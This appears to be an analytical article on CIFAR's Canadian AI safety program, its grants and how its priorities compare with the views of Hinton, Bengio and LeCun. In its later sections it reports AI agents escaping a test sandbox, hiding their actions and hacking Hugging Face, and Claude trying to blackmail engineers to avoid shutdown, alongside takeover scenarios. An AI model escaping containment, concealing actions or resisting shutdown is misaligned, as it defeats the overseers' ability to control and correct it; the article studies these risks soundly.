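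The Solution Network on courts deals with a similar problem in a setting where a single mistake could send someone to prison. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo lead a team that includes computer scientists and legal scholars. The team is concerned with fabricated images and videos, and with court documents in which a language model has invented material. It plans to build a free, open-source tool for court staff and people without lawyers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

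Grossman wants the tool to indicate when it is unsure. This is probably its most important feature, since a judge might give too much weight to a confident but wrong result. The team thinks even a tool that got 50% to 70% of the way to ruling out fake material would be a big help. That is plausible if courts use the tool to decide which items need an expert, but its results would be a poor basis for deciding a case. Generators keep improving, so the tool will need updating long after the two-year grant ends.

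The other Solution Network, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic, so platforms that use them may censor harmless posts. The team is creating what it expects to be the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin. People in Nigeria will help judge the data and the models.

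### Effects on people

Several of the March projects are experiments on people who use AI. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will study whether a chatbot becomes more politically persuasive as people keep talking to it. Earlier studies mostly measured one conversation, but most people use chatbots repeatedly. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare repeated conversations with single ones. They will also test whether the chatbot is more persuasive when it uses what people told it before. This should help separate the effect of familiarity from that of tailored arguments.

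Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is studying chatbots that express empathy in health care. He will use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to accept advice in general. If empathy increases only their willingness, patients will accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

Possnig, an economist at the University of Waterloo, is working with colleagues on how a community could decide what an AI system should do. One of their methods is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. People can show how strongly they feel about an issue, but each additional vote on it takes more credits than the last. The team also has to prevent groups from gaming the system, for example by splitting their votes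 among several accounts.

### Yonatan Kahn and the line between safety and capability

Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, has one of the four Alignment Project awards, but he studies how AI models learn in general. His work covers scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's error falls as its size or training data grows. In a simple case, the error is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 21%. AI companies use such formulas to plan larger models.

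Theorists often test their ideas on data much simpler than real text or images. When they use real data, they usually don't know the process that produced it. Kahn proposes simulated data from high-energy physics as a compromise. This data is complex, but the physicist who runs the simulation knows the underlying quantities, such as the mass of a particle, so researchers can check whether a model has learned those quantities or only superficial patterns.

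This could help with safety. A developer who can predict what a model will learn is more likely to notice a dangerous ability in advance, and a model that has learned the real structure of a problem may fail less often in new situations. But the same knowledge would also help a company train a more capable model with less data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to work on stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or on designing systems that don't attempt them. CIFAR's summary of Kahn's project mentions neither. Another of the 60 projects, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, also studies how models learn, but it includes testing whether developers can steer training toward aligned results. Kahn's application may have made a similar link to alignment, since reviewers assessed how relevant and usable each proposal was.

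Judged by its stated aims, Kahn's project is basic research that would have fitted in Learning in Machines & Brains. It would have been ineligible for CIFAR's 2026 call for Solution Networks, which excluded proposals mainly meant to advance a field of study. The project received 4% of the money awarded, too little to make the safety program a capability program, but CIFAR's "safety" total does include some research that a company could use just as easily to make AI more powerful.

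### Results so far

The award announcements describe what researchers plan to do, and none lists a published paper or a finished tool as the result of a grant. CIPHER was still in development when CIFAR reviewed its first year in January 2026. One March project will use Veracity, an open-source fact-checking tool that existed before the award. The first ten grants were for one year, so their results should be appearing by now if the projects kept to schedule. The Solution Networks and the March projects have longer to run. It is unclear whether a CIFAR grant helped pay for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's recent guidance on AI agents.

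CIFAR's 2025 Year in Review also featured two pieces of work by the national institutes. Mila's AI Safety Studio develops safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots, and the Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Davidson included both among the projects "awarded in 2025", but neither received any of the grants she counted, which all went to the ten Catalyst Projects and two Solution Networks.

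The program may still have paid for part of them indirectly, because some of the $27 million helps the institutes hire safety researchers. Amii likewise described its new five-person safety team as something it achieved alongside CIFAR's program. Vector's study is the closest to a finished result among the review's highlights, and it was probably Vector's own project, perhaps with some CIFAR funding.

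## How the program's priorities compare with its leaders' views

Most of CIFAR's safety grants deal with problems such as unreliable software, fake evidence and biased moderation. Of the three scientists who led Learning in Machines & Brains, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worry most about people losing control of AI altogether, while Yann LeCun thinks this won't happen. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, the co-directors of the safety program, have argued for their work mainly on practical grounds, saying Canada needs it if people are going to use AI.

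### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that nobody knew how to properly estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, but that 10% was not unreasonable, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be ten years or less. In October he gave the *Guardian* a range of 10% to 20% over the coming decades, the same site reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

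Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, called such percentages a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Hinton told Huang that he wanted people to understand that the risk was serious, and was not making a prediction. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang and Gomez are right that nobody calculated the number, but this does not show that the risk is small. Hinton also has an argument that does not depend on the number.

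*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes that argument from another interview. Suppose someone tells an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A smarter one would realize that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better, but even it might take control away from people, because control makes it easier to get things done. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares the regulation he wants to the approval of new drugs. In August 2025 he also proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" toward less powerful humans (Fortune, 2025), though this is more of an aim than a method.

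Bengio became alarmed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. By January 2026 he was more optimistic "by a big margin". He still thinks that a system trained to achieve goals can develop hidden ones, mislead its users or resist a shutdown. But he is now confident that researchers can build a system with no goals of its own, which he calls Scientist AI. It would make honest predictions about the world without acting in it, and people could use it to check what more autonomous systems are doing. Bengio admits that few other researchers who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence.

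LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he argued that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have, and that it is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over, because progress is gradual and spread over many fields. He added that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He thinks developing AI with suitable safety standards is safer than building a jet.

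If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, developers may be able to find and fix each problem while it is still small. His point about current abilities is less convincing. Software is a major exception, since an AI system would probably need to hack other computers to escape its developer's control. Even outside mathematics and software, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped discover a new enzyme system in September 2026, as Ma reported.

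LeCun and Hinton also disagree about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton pointed out that the agents had worked together and hidden their actions from the researchers. Both have a point. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit a software flaw, and a better sandbox might have stopped them. But no human had told them to hack Hugging Face, and a developer can't rely on sandboxes alone once its agents are working on the open internet.

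LeCun also complained that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push". According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" for industry. LeCun argues that AI needs a new kind of system to understand the physical world. He therefore has a commercial reason to stress the limits of today's language models. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, raises money to deal with the danger he describes. These interests don't settle who is right.

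### Safety as a condition for adoption

In a February 2025 CIFAR webinar, which Lowey covered, Papernot and Régis argued that people will not adopt AI they think is unsafe and that research can make AI safer. Papernot concluded that safety is "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI" and to sustaining the innovation that AI makes possible.

The first premise looks wrong as a claim about consumers, because a useful product can evidently spread without a reputation for safety. Huge numbers of people started using chatbots after 2022, while some of the field's best-known scientists were warning about extinction. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which put that danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

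The premise is more convincing for institutions that have to answer for their mistakes. Papernot gave the example of Canada's public health care system, which holds a great deal of sensitive personal information. He said existing privacy technology does not protect this information well enough from general-purpose AI. A hospital that discovered its new AI tool could reveal patients' records would presumably stop using it. Régis also made a more modest claim, that unforeseen safety problems would set adoption back. This is easier to defend because it is consistent with people adopting AI first and losing trust in it later.

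The second premise is plausible, but research makes AI safer only if developers use the results. Papernot described one obstacle in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (September 2026). Cryptography could let companies prove how their systems work without revealing trade secrets, but it is still too expensive to use at scale. More research might make it cheaper. In other cases, a company may not use the results because it prefers to release its product sooner.

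The two premises also concern different things: whether people think AI is safe and whether it is. Advertising can make people trust an unsafe product, and good research can make them trust AI less. In June 2026, Papernot's own lab showed how to use free AI models to build a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) that changes its strategy as it spreads. The result probably didn't reassure people, although it gave defenders a head start. Public trust will follow actual safety only if someone independent tests AI systems and publishes the results, including unfavorable ones.

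Even if both premises are true, they have little bearing on harm that doesn't depend on adoption. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a test, so the number of people who had chosen to use them made no difference. A developer could lose control of a system it had never offered to the public. The case for preventing that has to rest on the size of the possible harm, which is the basis of Hinton and Bengio's argument.

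### Known risks and loss of control

In the same webinar, the co-directors said the program would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the longer-term possibility that far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. Lowey listed the near-term risks as deepfakes, misinformation, bias, discrimination, and threats to privacy and security.

A small program has good reasons to start there. People are already suffering these harms, so researchers can collect data on them and test whether a remedy works, which they can't do for human extinction. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse when AI is already doing harm.

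Warnings about extinction may draw attention away from present harms in television coverage, but CIFAR's program is a poor example of that. Governments set up safety institutes after a wave of calls for regulation from experts, some of whom were warning about extinction, according to a Canadian Press story published by the radio station CKOM in June 2025. In Canada, much of the resulting money went to research on present harms, so the warnings may well have helped that research more than they hurt it.

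Bengio's case for working on loss of control now is mainly about timing. He told Goldman that he expects a technical solution within "a reasonable number of years", and he hopes it will come before AI systems are powerful enough for their misalignment to cause terrible problems. Suppose a reliable way to control very capable AI takes eight years to develop, and the first system that needs it is ten years away. Researchers then have to start within two years, even if no current system is dangerous. If that system is 40 years away, they could wait three decades. Hinton's shrinking timescale therefore matters more for CIFAR's priorities than his 10% estimate.

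LeCun would mainly reply that gradual progress gives people time to react. But gradual progress can still be fast, and a warning is only useful if it leaves enough time to develop a remedy. Bengio thinks early warning signs have already appeared. In tests by Anthropic, for instance, Claude sometimes tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

Another objection is that research on today's models may not apply to the ones that turn out to be dangerous. LeCun expects future AI to need a completely new kind of system, and if he is right, some of the current work on controlling language models will be wasted. This objection applies more to small projects on existing models than to Scientist AI, which is itself a new design. But companies may not want Scientist AI. Bengio has said that they build agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck".

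CIFAR has moved somewhat from its starting point. Its first ten grants included one to Bengio, and a little under a fifth of the money so far has gone to projects mainly about alignment or control. Even so, the program fits LeCun's view at least as well as Bengio's. Someone who thought AI was like a jet engine would want better tests, clearer standards and fewer failures, and much of the program's research is about those things.

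The distinction between known risks and loss of control has also become less clear since February 2025. Agents that escape from a test and hack a company are now a known risk, but also a small example of what Bengio was worried about. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, according to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (The Canadian Press, 2026). If the co-directors applied their 2025 rule today, they would probably spend more on control.

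### Bengio's influence on the program

Besides his grant, Bengio's clearest link to the program is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that the British government commissioned in 2023. He oversaw the writing, with input from 96 researchers and officials. The first full edition came out on January 29, 2025, just before CIFAR opened its first call. Papernot said the program would try to answer some of the report's questions (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). The co-directors used the report to choose topics for the first few months.

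The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers and bias to loss of control. Systemic risks are wider effects on society, such as job losses, damage to the environment, and threats to privacy and copyright.

CIFAR seems to have used the report as a list of questions, and there is no sign that it divided its money among the three categories. To keep the program focused, the co-directors ruled out research on AI's energy use, even though the report covers environmental damage. None of the 24 projects is mainly about jobs or copyright either. The report also isn't a statement of Bengio's personal views, so a program could follow it closely without sharing his priorities. It makes no policy recommendations, and one of its main findings is that experts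 disagree about the risks.

It is harder to say whether Bengio's change of mind led CIFAR into safety work. He became alarmed around the start of 2023, and CIFAR got its new role in late 2024. In between, Canada decided to set up a safety institute, as Britain and the United States had. CIFAR was already running the national AI strategy, so it was an obvious choice to manage the research money whatever Bengio thought. He also didn't get everything he wanted from the government. In 2024 he urged a parliamentary committee to put even an imperfect AI law in place immediately, but the bill died.

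His influence was most likely indirect. Bengio and Hinton helped persuade governments to take AI risks seriously, governments created safety institutes, and the Canadian government turned to CIFAR, a charity it already funded. CIFAR had no separate plan for safety in 2022, which suggests that the federal money mattered more than any change of views within the organization.

Records from 2023 and early 2024 could settle whether the safety program came from pressure by CIFAR's own scientists or mostly from government policy. Evidence that CIFAR's board discussed a safety program, or asked the government to pay for one, before the Bletchley summit in November 2023 would point to the scientists. If the idea first appeared in the federal department's plans for the 2024 budget, CIFAR was mostly responding to policy. The department's notes on why it chose CIFAR over the granting councils would also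 help, especially if they mention Bengio's advice.

### LawZero

Bengio's influence on federal spending is much easier to see at LawZero, which he launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its early backers included the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. With $300 million from Canada and Germany, LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

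Canada's $150 million for LawZero is 1,500 times the $100,000 that CIFAR gave Bengio for his Catalyst Project. CIFAR spreads small grants over many teams and questions, so its program can survive even if most of them fail, whereas LawZero depends on one approach working. Small grants could not pay for that approach, because training and testing a new kind of model takes a great deal of computing power. In CIFAR's latest Catalyst round, at most $28,000 of a full two-year grant could go to computing.

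The bet could fail even if Scientist AI works, because a system that accurately predicts the results of different actions could help someone build a more capable agent. The agent would use those predictions to choose the action most likely to succeed. Bengio recognizes that others could misuse his work, and LawZero has appointed a board, whose members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, partly to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". Canada's largest investment in AI safety is also an investment in making AI more capable, since LawZero describes safety as "a core capability" and Bengio expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery.

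### Public research and independent testing

In June 2025 Régis said she was worried that governments were turning from safety to adoption, according to CKOM. She said Canada could respond by using its strength in research as soft power. The Canadian government was itself stressing AI's economic potential at the time, so the co-directors' argument that safety helps adoption was probably easier for it to accept than a warning about extinction.

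Governments have since partly returned to emphasizing AI oversight and safety. In September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, which several countries and major developers joined (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

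Régis told Lowey that she saw no easy solution to the gap between public and private spending, and that it would keep growing without more public research. In early 2025 Amazon expected to spend about US$25 billion a quarter on capital projects, mostly for AI. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of CIFAR's $27 million in about two hours. Papernot suggested making public money go further by using cryptography to shift the cost of testing and monitoring a system from regulators to its developer.

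By September 2026 he was calling for independent tests of powerful models before their release. He said the public currently depends on "trust instead of proof" because outsiders can't see what the companies' systems are doing. He wants universities to act as a "transparency bridge" by testing models in contained environments and reporting honestly on what they find. This plan is close to Hinton's proposal for independent evaluators. It depends on companies giving researchers access, which CAISI can't require.

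On cybersecurity, Papernot partly agrees with LeCun. He thinks AI is mostly exposing how weak existing defences are, and that basic measures such as stronger authentication would do more good than waiting for a sophisticated AI defence. But he is more worried than LeCun, because AI makes attacks much cheaper.

Hinton, Bengio, Papernot and Régis all signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which came out on October 13 with 420 signatories. Jeff Clune, the CIFAR Chair whose startup is trying to build self-improving AI, also signed. News reports on the Canadian signatories did not mention LeCun.

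The letter proposes that developers keep models off the internet at first if the models are capable of hacking, and that they report every security incident in which containment fails so that the details can eventually become public. It also proposes an international body to set standards for alignment and containment. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a global "technology stability board" a month earlier.

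The signatories acknowledge that people can see the recent incidents either as evidence that alignment research is needed or as the result of careless security and preventable with better sandboxes. LeCun holds the second view. The signatories conclude that both better alignment and stronger sandboxes are necessary, partly because researchers still have limited ability to predict what a model will do. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so Papernot and Régis could sign it without taking a position on Hinton's 10% estimate.
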